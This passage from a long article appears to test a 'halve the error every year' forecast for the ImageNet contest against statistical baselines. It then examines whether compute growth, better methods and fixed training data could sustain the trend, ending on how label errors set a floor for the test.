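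Forecast ranges are normally wide, even with better methods and longer records. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the spread of technologies that follow S-curves. Its 90% range for the world's solar electricity in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16.

Forecasters more often err in the other direction. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warns that forecast ranges tend to be too narrow because methods usually do worse on new data than on the data used to fit them. *Forecast Combination* (2016) cites a study in which ranges meant to contain the result 95% of the time did so only 71% to 87% of the time. It attributes this mainly to uncertainty about which model to choose, which most formulas ignore. The random-walk formula also ignores this uncertainty, since it assumes a log scale and constant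 drift. Using the reciprocal scale instead would give a central forecast of 5.6%.

### Damped trends

The random walk with drift assumes that the average rate of progress will continue indefinitely. Many forecasters prefer to assume that a trend will fade, and the standard way to model this is a damped trend. The forecaster picks a number φ (phi) between 0 and 1 and multiplies the expected change by φ in the first year, φ² in the second, φ³ in the third and so on. With φ = 1 the trend continues in full, and with φ = 0 the method gives the no-change forecast. With values in between, the forecast gradually flattens out.

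Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested the idea on the 1,001 series from the first M competition, Makridakis and colleagues' comparison of 21 automatic forecasting methods. The series were mostly business and economic data, such as company sales. For each series, Gardner and McKenzie hid the last values (6 for yearly data, 8 for quarterly and 18 for monthly), fitted the method, including φ, to the rest, and forecast the hidden values.

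They measured the average miss as a percentage of the true value.

| Steps ahead | Damped trend | Full trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |
| All horizons | 16.2% | 18.1% |

Damping helped little one step ahead but more at longer horizons, where undamped trends tended to overshoot. The typical benefit was smaller than these averages suggest, since the median forecast error over all horizons was 8.4% with damping and 8.8% without. Much of the average gain therefore came from avoiding a few very bad forecasts.

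The benefit was even smaller for yearly data, which is what the contest produces. In a subset of 111 series, the fitting procedure damped the trend in only about 20% of the yearly series, because most of them had strong, steady trends. The two methods were about equally accurate on these yearly series. The procedure damped the trend in more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, where trends were far more erratic.

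Forecasters have disagreed about whether to damp every trend. Gardner and McKenzie thought doing so was too cautious, and pointed to FORSYS, a commercial system that damped every trend. It had one of the best median scores in the competition but missed some strongly trending series by a very wide margin. But Gardner's later review, *Exponential smoothing*, finds that applying a damped trend to every series is still difficult to beat.

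The two positions differ less than they seem to if φ is estimated from the data. *Why the damped trend works* (2011) examined fits of the damped-trend method to the series of the M3 competition, a later round of the same contest. The fitted parameters usually reduced the method to one of its simpler special cases, which range from a plain random walk to a fixed trend. Its success may therefore come more from choosing a suitable simple method for each series than from the damping itself.

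Four yearly changes are too few to choose φ in this way. If anything, they are evidence against damping, because the two largest falls in log error came in 2012 and 2014 and the smallest came first. A forecaster who still wanted to be cautious could pick a mild value such as φ = 0.9. With the average change of −0.36, this raises the 2015 forecast only from 4.6% to 4.8%, but the 2017 forecast from 2.3% to 2.8%. The damped forecast eventually levels off at about 0.26%. That limit comes entirely from the choice of φ, and with φ = 0.8 it would be about 1.6%.

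## Scoring the forecasts against the results

The halving rule is easy to test on past contests by halving the previous year's best error for each year from 2011 to 2017 and comparing the result with the winner's actual error. Farmer and Lafond prefer this kind of test to fitting a curve to the whole record, because it mimics real forecasting and shows how well the forecasts would have done. They think it matters most when the model is wrong in some way, as any simple model of progress probably is.

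A miss is hard to judge without a baseline, so the scorecard below also includes the no-change forecast, which predicts that next year's best error rate will equal this year's.

### The scorecard

The miss is the absolute difference between the natural logarithms of the forecast and the result. For 2016, the halving rule predicts half of 2015's 3.567%, or 1.78%, and the winner's error rate was 2.991%. Their logarithms are 0.58 and 1.10, so the miss is 0.52, and the result was e^0.52, or about 1.7, times the forecast. A forecast that was too high by the same factor would have the same miss. A small miss is close to the percentage error, so a miss of 0.07 means the forecast was off by about 7%.

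| Year | Result | Halving forecast | Miss | No-change forecast | Miss | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8% | 14.1% | 0.60 | 28.2% | 0.09 | No change |
| 2012 | 16.42% | 12.9% | 0.24 | 25.8% | 0.45 | Halving |
| 2013 | 11.74% | 8.21% | 0.36 | 16.42% | 0.34 | No change |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 5.87% | 0.13 | 11.74% | 0.57 | Halving |
| 2015 | 3.567% | 3.33% | 0.07 | 6.66% | 0.62 | Halving |
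| 2016 | 2.991% | 1.78% | 0.52 | 3.567% | 0.18 | No change |
| 2017 | 2.251% | 1.50% | 0.41 | 2.991% | 0.28 | No change |
| Average | | | 0.33 | | 0.36 | |

The halving rule missed by less on average but was closer in only three of the seven years. Neither lead means much. The two forecasts nearly tied in 2013, and if Clarifai's program had mislabeled about 130 fewer photographs out of 100,000, the halving rule would have been closer in four years.

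The average misses depend only on the first and last error rates in the series, because the halving rule was too low every year and the no-change forecast was too high every year. Each year's two misses therefore add up to 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The halving rule has the smaller average miss if the error rate falls by a factor of more than 11.3 over seven years, and it fell by a factor of 12.5.

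Measuring the misses in percentage points instead of logarithms would change the result only for 2013. The halving rule was 3.5 points too low that year and the no-change forecast was 4.7 points too high, so halving would have counted as more accurate. But logarithms weight the years more fairly. In points, more than half of the rule's total miss comes from 2011 alone, because error rates were much higher then.

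The first four rows aren't a real test of the rule, since the forum commenter proposed it after seeing those results. Only the 2015, 2016 and 2017 results came afterwards. Over the first four years, the average miss was 0.33 for the rule and 0.36 for assuming no progress, and both averages were the same over the last three. A forecaster who scored the rule in early 2015 would have found it only slightly better than assuming no progress, although its forecast for that year turned out to be its best.

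### The 2015 result

In *Discussion of concrete near-to-middle term trends in AI*, the commenter forecast an error of 3% for the 2015 contest. Microsoft won with 3.567%, which was 19% above the commenter's figure and 7% above the 3.33% that an exact halving gives. The winning error reached 3% a year late, when Trimps-Soushen won in 2016 with 2.991%.

Both forecasts were closer than any of the trends fitted to earlier results. The fitted trends predicted error rates between 4.4% and 5.2%, missing by 0.21 to 0.38, while the commenter missed by 0.17 and the exact rule by 0.07. The trends gave some weight to the years of slower improvement before 2014, and the error rate fell faster in 2015 than in any other year.

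Only the forecast that repeated the previous year's ratio of 0.57 did better than the halving rule. It gave 3.8%, a miss of 0.06. Both methods did well because they assumed the error rate would fall at least roughly as fast as it had in 2014.

The rule's success also depended on which result the forecaster halved. Halving Microsoft's 4.94% error rate from early 2015 gives a forecast of 2.5%, a miss of 0.37, which is about as bad as the worst fitted trend.

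### The failures of 2016 and 2017

Halving the 2015 error rate gave a forecast of 1.78% for 2016. The winner's actual error rate was 2.991%, which was 68% higher, a difference of about 1,200 photographs. Halving the 2016 rate gave a forecast of 1.50% for 2017, and WMW's actual rate of 2.251% was 51% higher.

In 2016 the whole field missed the forecast, not just the winner. ImageNet's page for that year shows ten teams with a lower naming error than the previous year's best program, Microsoft's, which had 3.567%. None got far ahead of it, as all ten had errors between 2.99% and 3.54%. Participation hadn't fallen yet either. Park and colleagues count 157 entries in 2015, 172 in 2016 and 115 in 2017.

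Members of the WMW team describe their 2017 program in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2017). Its main new part is a small block that lets a network strengthen useful internal signals and weaken the others. They report an error rate roughly 25% lower than the 2016 winner's. That won the contest, but it was only about half the reduction the halving rule required.

These one-year forecasts make the rule look more accurate than it would over a longer range, because each one starts from the latest actual result. A forecast for 2017 made in early 2015 would have halved 6.66% three times, giving 0.83%. The actual error was 2.7 times as large.

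### The average rate

The seven changes in log error average −0.361, which is equivalent to multiplying the error by 0.70 each year. At that rate the error takes about 23 months to halve, nearly twice the rule's 12 months.

Seven changes are too few to determine the average rate precisely. Their standard deviation is 0.20, so their average has a standard error of 0.20/√7, or 0.075. If the changes are independent and normally distributed, the 90% range for the halving time is about 16 to 39 months. That range is wide, but 12 months lies well outside it, so "half every year" can be rejected fairly confidently as the average rate.

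The estimated halving time doesn't depend much on which results one counts. It is about 21 months for the contests from 2012 on, when the test had stopped changing, and about 22 months for the second-placed teams over all seven years.

A forecaster couldn't have known the seven-year average in advance, but could have averaged the changes seen so far before each contest. This method needs at least one earlier change, so its first forecast is for 2012. The table compares average misses from 2012 to 2017.

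| Method | Average miss, 2012–2017 |
|---|---|
| Average of all earlier log changes | 0.22 |
| Last error ratio repeated | 0.22 |
| Halving rule | 0.29 |
| No-change forecast | 0.41 |

The halving rule does better here than in the seven-year scorecard because this comparison leaves out 2011, its worst year. It is still less accurate overall than both methods that take their rate from the data. The average-change method was closer in only three of the six years (2013, 2016 and 2017), but its misses varied less in size. The largest was 0.36, while the halving rule missed by more than 0.4 twice.

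### A nearly perfect forecast for 2017

The forecast for 2017 assumed that the error rate would keep falling at its average pace from 2010 to 2014. It gave 2.26%, which differed from WMW's score by about 5 photographs in 100,000. The same method gave a forecast that was 30% too high for 2015 and one of 3.24% for 2016, which was 8% too high.

The close match in 2017 was luck. Based on the method's estimate of its uncertainty, a three-year forecast should be this close only about once in 270 attempts. A different set of 100,000 test photographs could easily have changed the winner's score by 50 photographs in either direction, which is more than the gap between the forecast and the result.

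The match depends heavily on the year the projection starts. Each forecast below uses the average of all the changes up to its starting year.

| Forecast made after the contest of | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 4.2% |
| 2013 | 3.6% |
| 2014 | 2.3% |
| 2015 | 1.6% |
| 2016 | 2.1% |

The forecast made after 2015 was much less accurate than the one made after 2014, even though it used more data and covered a shorter period. It started from an unusually good result, and its average now included a year of unusually fast improvement.

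The 2017 result gives some support to the log scale over the reciprocal scale, which gave a forecast of 4.2%, and the raw scale, which gave a negative error rate. The log-odds forecast of 1.9% is too close to the log forecast for one result to show which scale is better.

### A change of trend or a return to the average

The error fell by 43% in 2014 and 46% in 2015, but by only 16% in 2016 and 25% in 2017. One explanation is that the trend changed after 2015. In 2016 and 2017, the error was on average 0.79 times the previous year's, which is a halving time of about three years.

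The other explanation is that the underlying rate of progress stayed the same and 2014 and 2015 happened to be fast years. If yearly progress varies at random around an average, a slower year will usually follow a very fast one, even if nothing has slowed progress down. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Rules like this one are especially vulnerable to it because people tend to notice a trend just after its most impressive results. The forum comment appeared after the contest's fastest year up to then.

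A forecaster can't tell from regression to the mean when the slower year will come. One who expected it in 2015 would have been wrong, because the error rate fell even faster that year.

This explanation has two versions, which give different forecasts. In the random-walk model that Farmer and Lafond use, a lucky gain is permanent, so the error should have kept falling from its 2015 value of 3.567% at the average rate. At the 2010–2014 rate, it would have reached 1.7% in 2017. The older model treats the data as noise around a fixed line, so the series drifts back to the line after a lucky gain, which gives a 2017 forecast of 2.26%. The actual result was 2.251%, much closer to the fixed-line forecast.

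But this is one series over two years, and the random walk did better on average across the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied. The contest has only eight data points, and they warn that most of their own records, which often have 15 or 20, are far too short for the standard statistical tests that tell the two models apart.

The results are suggestive but not strong evidence that the trend changed. Of the seven changes in the series, those in 2016 and 2017 are two of the three smallest. If the changes had come in a random order, the probability of this would be 1 in 7. It is reasonable to leave out 2011, because no winner before 2012 used deep learning. The last two changes are then the two smallest of six, which would have a probability of 1 in 15. The evidence is weaker than these probabilities suggest, because one would only think to test the last two years after seeing that they were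 slow.

For a forecast one year ahead, it hardly matters whether we use the average rate of improvement or the slower one. Starting from an error rate of 2.251%, the forecasts for 2018 are 1.6% and 1.8%, which differ by less than the method's typical forecasting error. Over five years the gap grows to nearly a factor of two, 0.37% against 0.71%, but the contest ended before it could produce the results needed to compare them. Evidence about a change of trend therefore has to come from the methods, the labels and the contest itself.

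### Did the results fall inside the forecast ranges?

The random walk with drift also gives a 90% range for each year from 2013 on, since estimating a spread requires two earlier changes. Each range below uses only the results known before that contest.

| Year | Central forecast | 90% range | Result | Forecast chance of a lower result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 12.5% | 1.7–91% | 11.74% | 44% |
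| 2014 | 8.8% | 4.7–16.4% | 6.66% | 16% |
| 2015 | 4.6% | 2.7–7.9% | 3.567% | 17% |
| 2016 | 2.4% | 1.4–3.9% | 2.991% | 82% |
| 2017 | 2.1% | 1.3–3.3% | 2.251% | 64% |

All five results fell inside their forecast ranges. The error ranges forecast in early 2015 for the later contests, 1.4–7.4% for 2016 and 0.75–6.8% for 2017, also contained the actual results.

Five correct forecasts out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds. A method whose ranges contained the result only 70% of the time would still get five in a row about 17% of the time. The 2013 range was also so wide that it was almost certain to contain the result.

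As a finer check, the last column gives the forecast probability that the winning error rate would be lower than it actually was. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* applies the same check, called the probability integral transform, to forecasts of technology costs. If the ranges are about right, these percentages should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 over many forecasts. They would bunch around 50 if the ranges were too wide, and near 0 and 100 if the ranges were too narrow. The contest's five values show neither pattern clearly, though five is a small number for this check.

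### The score for localization

Localization, the box-drawing task, is a harder test for all of these methods, because its error fell slowly in every year except 2015.

The halving rule was closer than the no-change forecast only in 2015, and even then its forecast of 12.7% was well above Microsoft's 9.0%. Its average miss from 2012 to 2017 was 0.49, compared with 0.32 for the no-change forecast. The average error ratio over those six years was 0.73, equivalent to a halving time of about 26 months. That is close to the figure for the naming task, but no single year matched this average rate. More than half of the total fall in log error came from the 2015 drop.

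The forecast range for 2015 was far too high. The three previous changes were small and very similar, so the method projected steady progress. It gave a central forecast of 21.3% and a 90% range of 18.5% to 24.5%. The actual error rate was less than half the lower limit, and the forecast had put the chance of a rate that low at under 0.2%. Adding the 2015 drop to the data widened the range for 2016 to between 2.0% and 19%. This range contained the result of 7.7%, but it was too wide to be much help in predicting the winner's score.

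## Checking whether the causes of the fall will continue

The forecasts so far use only the contests' dates and error rates, not the causes of the fall. The error fell because researchers found better designs, trained them on faster machines and entered the contest in larger numbers. The fall can continue at the same pace only if these causes continue too, so a forecaster should ask whether each one was a one-time step or something that can grow every year.

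### Gains that a team can make only once

AlexNet, the 2012 winner, was a deep network, which passes an image through a series of layers and learns every layer's settings from examples. The idea was decades old, but earlier computers weren't powerful enough for it. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, credit the change to graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once. Moving training to these chips made it 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012, when the Toronto team trained AlexNet on two of them in five or six days.

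A team can make that move only once. After it, faster chips help only as quickly as manufacturers improve them.

The gains of 2014 and 2015 came largely from adding layers. AlexNet has 8 layers, Google's 2014 network has 22 and the deepest of Microsoft's 2015 networks has 152. Very deep networks had been hard to train. Microsoft got around this with residual connections, which add the input of a group of layers to its output, so that the group only has to learn a correction.

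The effect of a better design can be separated from the effect of more computing. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained several well-known networks on the contest's images. Each of the networks below was trained with 90 passes through the training set. Their errors are higher than the contest scores because each network was tested alone and on only the central part of each picture.

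| Network | Operations per image (AlexNet = 1) | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 21.0% |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 2.6 | 12.0% |
| VGG-11 (2014) | 10.4 | 13.2% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 5.0 | 7.2% |

ResNet-50, a smaller relative of Microsoft's winning network, needs half as much computing as VGG-11 and makes little more than half as many errors. Most of that improvement must come from its design. But once every team uses residual connections, no team can gain further by adding them. That may partly explain why ten teams beat Microsoft's score in 2016 but none beat it by much.

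Combining several networks also lowers the error rate, but only up to a limit. Pooling their answers, as Microsoft did with six networks in early 2015, helps because different networks make different mistakes. If those differences behave like independent noise, averaging *k* networks reduces the variance of the noise to 1/*k* of the original. Six networks then remove five-sixths of the variance that pooling can remove, and a seventh removes only another 2%. Each additional network takes as much computation to train as the one before.

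### More entrants

More teams could lower the best error by trying more ideas. Park and colleagues give the number of entries for each year.

| Year | Entries | Fall in the best error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 35 | – |
| 2011 | 15 | 9% |
| 2012 | 29 | 36% |
| 2013 | 81 | 29% |
| 2014 | 123 | 43% |
| 2015 | 157 | 46% |
| 2016 | 172 | 16% |
| 2017 | 115 | 25% |

Up to 2015, years with more entries mostly had larger falls in the error rate. But 2016 had the most entries and the smallest fall since 2011. The entry counts are a rough guide, because they cover all the contest's tasks and a team could submit several entries. Larger falls may also have led to more entries, since fast progress attracts entrants.

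Even if having more entries improves the winning result, the number of entries must keep multiplying for the improvement to continue. Suppose the entries' log errors are independent and normally distributed. The best of 29 entries should then be about 2.0 standard deviations better than the average entry, and the best of 157 about 2.7. Doubling the number to 314 would add only about 0.2. Real teams copy from one another, so the gain from luck alone is probably even smaller.

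### The power law between error and compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a better candidate for a cause that can keep growing. A team with enough machines can train a larger network or train the same one for longer.

Researchers usually describe the relation between error and compute as a power law:

error = *k* × *C*^(−*b*),

where *C* is compute and *k* and *b* are constants. Taking logarithms gives log error = log *k* − *b* log *C*, a straight line with slope −*b*. Multiplying compute by any fixed factor therefore multiplies the error by a fixed factor, wherever one starts. Halving the error takes 2^(1/*b*) times the compute.

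The power law also suggests why log error might fall in a straight line over time. If compute grows by a factor *g* every year, the yearly error ratio stays at *g*^(−*b*). The straight line therefore depends on exponential growth in compute. If teams stop increasing their compute, the line flattens even though the power law still holds.

Thompson and colleagues begin with a rough theoretical estimate of *b*. In statistical learning theory, a typical prediction error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times as many examples. A deep network must also grow in proportion to its training data, and the compute needed to train it is proportional to its size times the amount of data. Halving the error therefore takes at least 16 times the compute. This estimate is for root mean squared error, but they argue that similar reasoning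 applies to the share of wrong labels.

The measured compute requirement is much higher. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* reviewed 1,058 papers in image classification and four other fields. Few papers gave enough detail about the compute they used, so the main ImageNet estimate comes from 51 models. The study plotted the logarithm of each model's top-1 error against the logarithm of its compute and fitted a straight line with a slope of −0.11. On that line, ten times the compute cuts the error by 22%.

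A slope of −0.11 means that the compute needed grows as about the ninth power of performance, where performance is 1 divided by the error. Halving the error therefore takes about 2⁹ = 512 times the compute. The 95% interval for the power is 7 to 13.9, which means each halving takes between 128 and about 15,000 times the compute.

Compute explained 43% of the variance in log error among these models, so more than half came from other things. Compute here is the number of operations in a single pass through the network, which leaves out how many images the team trained on and for how long. For the 13 models with an estimate of the work done by the training hardware, compute grew with roughly the 14th power of the reduction in error, so halving the error took about 16,000 times the compute.

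In a later version of the study, Thompson and colleagues expanded the collection to 1,527 papers and counted operations over the whole of training. The slope is now −0.08, which corresponds to a power of 12.5, with an interval from 10.6 to 14.1. Halving the error rate therefore takes over 5,000 times the compute, about ten times the earlier estimate. Compute explains 71% of the variance, and the relation looks firmer than in the earlier version. The earlier figure of roughly 500 times is better treated as a favourable estimate than as a measured constant.

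### Better methods as saved compute

Progress depends on training compute and also on better methods, which get more out of each operation. Hernandez and Brown measured this by training later networks only until each one matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy, which they put at 79.1%, and counting the operations. AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training images. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes and about half as many operations per image, so its total was 44 times smaller. They estimated that the compute required to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. The compute required to match ResNet-50 fell tenfold in four years, which they found was a halving time of 17 months.

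The size of the saving depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and counting only those would reduce the saving from 44-fold to 30-fold. A smoother schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step, often made the newer networks look 2 to 4 times more efficient without noticeably changing their final accuracy.

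Hernandez and Brown attribute the saving mainly to batch normalisation, residual connections, sparser connections within the network, automated searches for good designs, and choosing a suitable network size. Each looks like a gain that a team can make only once, but they arrived one after another and together produced a fairly steady trend. A forecaster therefore has to judge whether new inventions will keep arriving as fast as the old ones did.

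Improving methods at a steady rate may take more and more people. Hernandez and Brown cite a study of computer chips by Bloom and others, which found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The same could be true of image recognition, but the number of contest entries fell by a third in 2017.

Researchers also disagree about how much can be inferred about record scores from these reductions in compute. Thompson and colleagues suspect that better methods help less in setting a new record than in reaching a lower accuracy, such as AlexNet's. Hernandez and Brown think their figure is more likely to understate progress than overstate it. It starts from AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own advantage over earlier programs, which would have needed far more compute to match it, if they could match it at all.

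In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used published results, instead of retraining the networks, to estimate how much compute better methods save. They analysed 124 ImageNet models, extending a collection by Thompson and colleagues. In their statistical model, top-1 accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for compute and one for training data. Each curve also rises with the year of publication, to represent better methods. They could then calculate how much extra compute would raise accuracy as much as a year of better methods.

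Erdil and Besiroglu found that better methods halve the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Their 95% interval, 4 to 25 months, is wide enough to include Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months. They suggest that the earlier estimate was slower partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. In their model, the halving time is 7.7 months for a target of 60% top-1 accuracy and 0.7 months for 88%, which early designs could hardly reach with any amount of compute.

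They also calculated how much each cause contributed to the improvement from one particular network to another. The result depends on the order in which one changes the year, the compute and the data, so they averaged over all possible orders.

| Comparison | Better methods | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
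| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |

ViT-e is a much larger and later network, trained on far more images. The top row is closest to the contest years, when better methods caused most of the fall in the error rate. Afterwards, compute and data contributed more, and both cost money.

The nine-month figure is an average over the whole period. Erdil and Besiroglu built a constant rate into their model because they had too little data to let it vary, and they warn against concluding that the pace really was constant. Their estimate is therefore no evidence that better methods will keep arriving at that rate, but a forecaster has to assume they will.

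### Working the check

The compute of the largest AI systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, according to Thompson and colleagues. If methods halve the compute needed every nine months, a given amount of compute is worth 2^(12/9), or about 2.5 times, as much a year later. Multiplying the two gives the growth in effective compute, the amount of old-style compute that would produce the same result:

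10 × 2.5 = 25-fold a year.

With a slope of −0.11, the yearly error ratio is 25^(−0.11) = 0.70. The causes therefore support a fall of about 30% a year, which matches the contest's average. Halving the error every year would take roughly 500-fold yearly growth in effective compute. Methods supply 2.5-fold, so teams would have to use about 200 times more compute each year.

The match is less impressive than it looks, for several reasons.

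The slope of −0.11 describes top-1 error, while the contest average is for top-5 error, which fell faster. In the comparison by He and colleagues, top-5 error fell twice as much as top-1 error on a log scale. The same holds over a longer period. AlexNet had a top-1 error of about 37% and a top-5 error of about 17%. NoisyStudent, a 2019 record holder that used outside images, had 11.6% and 1.3%, so top-1 error fell by a factor of about 3 and top-5 error by a factor of about 13. If the log of top-5 error falls twice as fast, squaring the yearly ratio for top-1 error gives the ratio for top-5 error. The ratio of 0.70 becomes 0.49, which is almost exactly a halving.

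Tenfold growth, however, is far too high for the contest. It describes the largest training runs, which by the end of the period included programs for playing Go and translating text. Image classifiers grew more slowly. Thompson and colleagues report that ResNeXt-101 trained on 8 graphics processors for over 10 days in 2017. That is at least 80 processor-days, compared with about 11 for AlexNet five years earlier, a 7-fold increase, or about 1.5-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown put the normal improvement in chips at 11-fold over seven years, or 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying the two yearly rates gives growth of about 2.1-fold a year for classifiers of this kind, though this is a crude estimate from only two networks.

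The calculation may also count better methods twice. Newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods, so part of what looks like the effect of compute may come from methods. Thompson and colleagues tested this by adding the year of publication to the fit. In the first version, the slope stayed at −0.11, and three years of better methods had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. In the later version, the slope shrank from −0.082 to −0.065, which suggests some double counting.

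The table shows how much each assumption affects the result. Unless it states otherwise, each row assumes that compute grows tenfold a year, that better methods are equivalent to a further 2.5-fold increase in compute each year, and that the slope is −0.11. The last column squares the yearly ratio to convert it to top-5 error.

| Assumption | Yearly fall, top-1 error | Yearly fall, top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
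| As in the calculation above | 30% | 51% |
| Power of 7 instead of 9 | 37% | 60% |
| Power of 13.9 instead of 9 | 21% | 37% |
| Methods halve compute every 4 months | 38% | 62% |
| Methods halve compute every 25 months | 25% | 44% |
| Slope of −0.08 | 23% | 40% |
| Slope of −0.065 and a separate year trend | 18% | 33% |
| Compute grows 2.1-fold a year | 17% | 31% |

The case against a yearly halving therefore depends on how fast the contest's own compute grew. If it grew tenfold, a halving of top-5 error would have been quite plausible, but if it grew at closer to the rate for image classifiers, the expected fall is again near 30%, because the two corrections happen to cancel. A forecaster using this check should find out how much compute past winners used instead of borrowing a growth rate from other systems.

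The slopes also come from models in general, while a contest forecast concerns the best one. Thompson and colleagues ran a second fit for the lowest error at a given amount of compute and found that the compute needed rises with the 11th power of the factor by which error falls. At that rate, halving the error takes about 2,000 times the compute.

### How long compute can keep growing

If compute grows tenfold a year, it grows 10-million-fold in seven years. Thompson and colleagues point out that much of the increase came from running more machines for longer, so costs rose nearly as fast as compute. Training NoisyStudent in 2019 took six days on about 1,000 of Google's specialised chips.

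Better chips and methods would continue to lower the error rate even with a fixed budget. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.5-fold, effective compute grows about 3.5-fold. With a slope of −0.11, top-1 error falls by 13% a year. It would halve in about five years, and top-5 error in about two and a half. Faster progress would have to come from higher spending, or from methods improving faster than they have.

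Thompson and colleagues also projected the cost of lower error rates at 2020 prices and efficiency. They estimated a cost of about $1 million for an 11.5% top-1 error, the record at the time. Reaching 5% would take about 100,000 times as much compute and cost around $100 billion. They don't expect anyone to pay this, and offer the figure to show how much efficiency would have to improve.

These projections depend heavily on the choice of curve. The same researchers also fitted a curve in which each fixed reduction in error, measured in percentage points, multiplies the compute by the same amount. It fits the known results about as well, but it puts the cost of reaching a 5% error rate at 10¹⁹ dollars. A forecaster who extrapolates from compute instead of dates still has to choose a scale, and past results don't settle that choice any better than they did for the yearly errors.

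### When the training images stay the same

Training data can also grow, but not in the contest's main track, where every team had the same 1.28 million images from 2012 on. The fixed dataset limits what larger networks can achieve.

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, measured this limit directly. They trained versions of ResNet-50 with between 1/4,096 of the usual number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and the full number. They combined these with training sets from 1/64 of ImageNet up to all of it. When they enlarged the network and kept the data fixed, the error at first fell roughly as a power law and then levelled off. Adding data to a network of fixed size had the same effect. For *n* training images and *m* parameters, the core of their formula is

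error ≈ *a* × *n*^(−α) + *b* × *m*^(−β) + *c*.

The full version also covers very small networks and training sets, whose error is close to that of random guessing. The constant *c* is the error that remains however large the network and training set are, for example because some labels are wrong.

A power law can bend when the total error is a sum of parts and only one of them is falling. Suppose that network size accounts for 4 percentage points of error and the fixed data for 2. If researchers halve the first part every year, the total falls from 6% to 4%, 3% and then 2.5%, giving yearly error ratios of 0.67, 0.75 and 0.83. Progress in the contest slowed in a similar way after 2015, but one-off gains running out would have produced much the same pattern.

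Erdil and Besiroglu's model contains a limit of this kind too. Their central estimates imply that a network trained only on the official images with the methods of 2012 would have a top-1 error of about 14%, however much compute it used. Given the uncertainty in the main data parameter alone, that limit could be anywhere from 9% to 23%. Better use of the same data lowers it only slowly, to about 13% by 2017. Designs from 2021 reached about 13% without extra images, so the limit is not obviously wrong.

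Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested how well their formula forecasts. They fitted it to ImageNet results from networks with at most 1/16 of the full number of parameters, trained on at most 1/8 of the images, then used it to predict the error for larger combinations of network and dataset. The predictions were off by an average of 4.5% of the true error. In the contest, the halving rule was typically off by several times as much.

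The comparison makes the formula look better than it should, because the formula was tested on an easier problem. Every network in the test had the same basic design and training settings, and only the scale changed. A forecaster in early 2015 could have used such a formula to estimate what a larger version of Google's 2014 network would score. The formula couldn't have predicted residual connections, which accounted for much of that year's fall in error.

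## Checking how near the error is to the limit of the test

The error floor is the lowest error rate a correct system could score, given wrong or ambiguous labels in the test set. Near the floor, the error rate can stop falling even if researchers keep finding better methods and buying more computing, because the test can't measure much more improvement. If the floor is 2%, an error rate of 4% can halve only once.

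### Where the floor comes from

Some labels are wrong, so a program that names the object correctly is marked as making an error. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) shows a suspension bridge labelled "pier" and a sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that looks almost the same to a non-expert.

The organisers' workers voted on one proposed category at a time, without comparing it with the other 999, which made labelling mistakes likely. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, give the example of a feather boa labelled "quill". That label seems plausible to someone who doesn't know that "feather boa" is also one of the categories.

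When a picture shows objects from several categories, the label may not name the most prominent one. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) gives an example labeled "picket fence" in which the fence is in the background, behind a groom and a gown. Some categories also overlap or can't be told apart. The list includes both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and an African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker".

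Scoring by top-5 error removes most of the problems caused by multiple objects and overlapping categories, because a program can answer both "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Shankar and colleagues found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the pictures they checked. Those pictures had an average of 2.3 correct labels, so five guesses are usually enough to include them all. With only one guess, a program that picked at random among the correct labels would be marked wrong on up to about 10% of all the pictures. Five guesses can also help when the label is wrong, because the wrong label is often a similar category. For example, a program that can't distinguish the two snakes will list both.

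Duplicate pictures can also cause fewer errors under top-5 scoring than under top-1. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports that 797 of the 50,000 validation images also appear, pixel for pixel, in the training set, each with a different label. A program that had memorized the training set perfectly would get its first guess wrong on all 797, but its five guesses could still include the expected label.

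Top-5 scoring lowers the floor, but it also hides real mistakes. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle but not its kind can list all five and be marked correct. Shankar and colleagues rescored 72 programs, allowing one guess and accepting any correct label. The median program's accuracy was 8.9 points higher than its top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than its top-5 accuracy.

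### How many labels are wrong

The organisers estimated that 0.3% of the labels are wrong, but they found only 5 bad labels in their sample, so the 95% range from chance alone is about 0.1% to 0.8%. Later studies used the validation images because the test labels are secret. The organisers divided the pictures between the two sets at random, so the labels should be about equally reliable in both.

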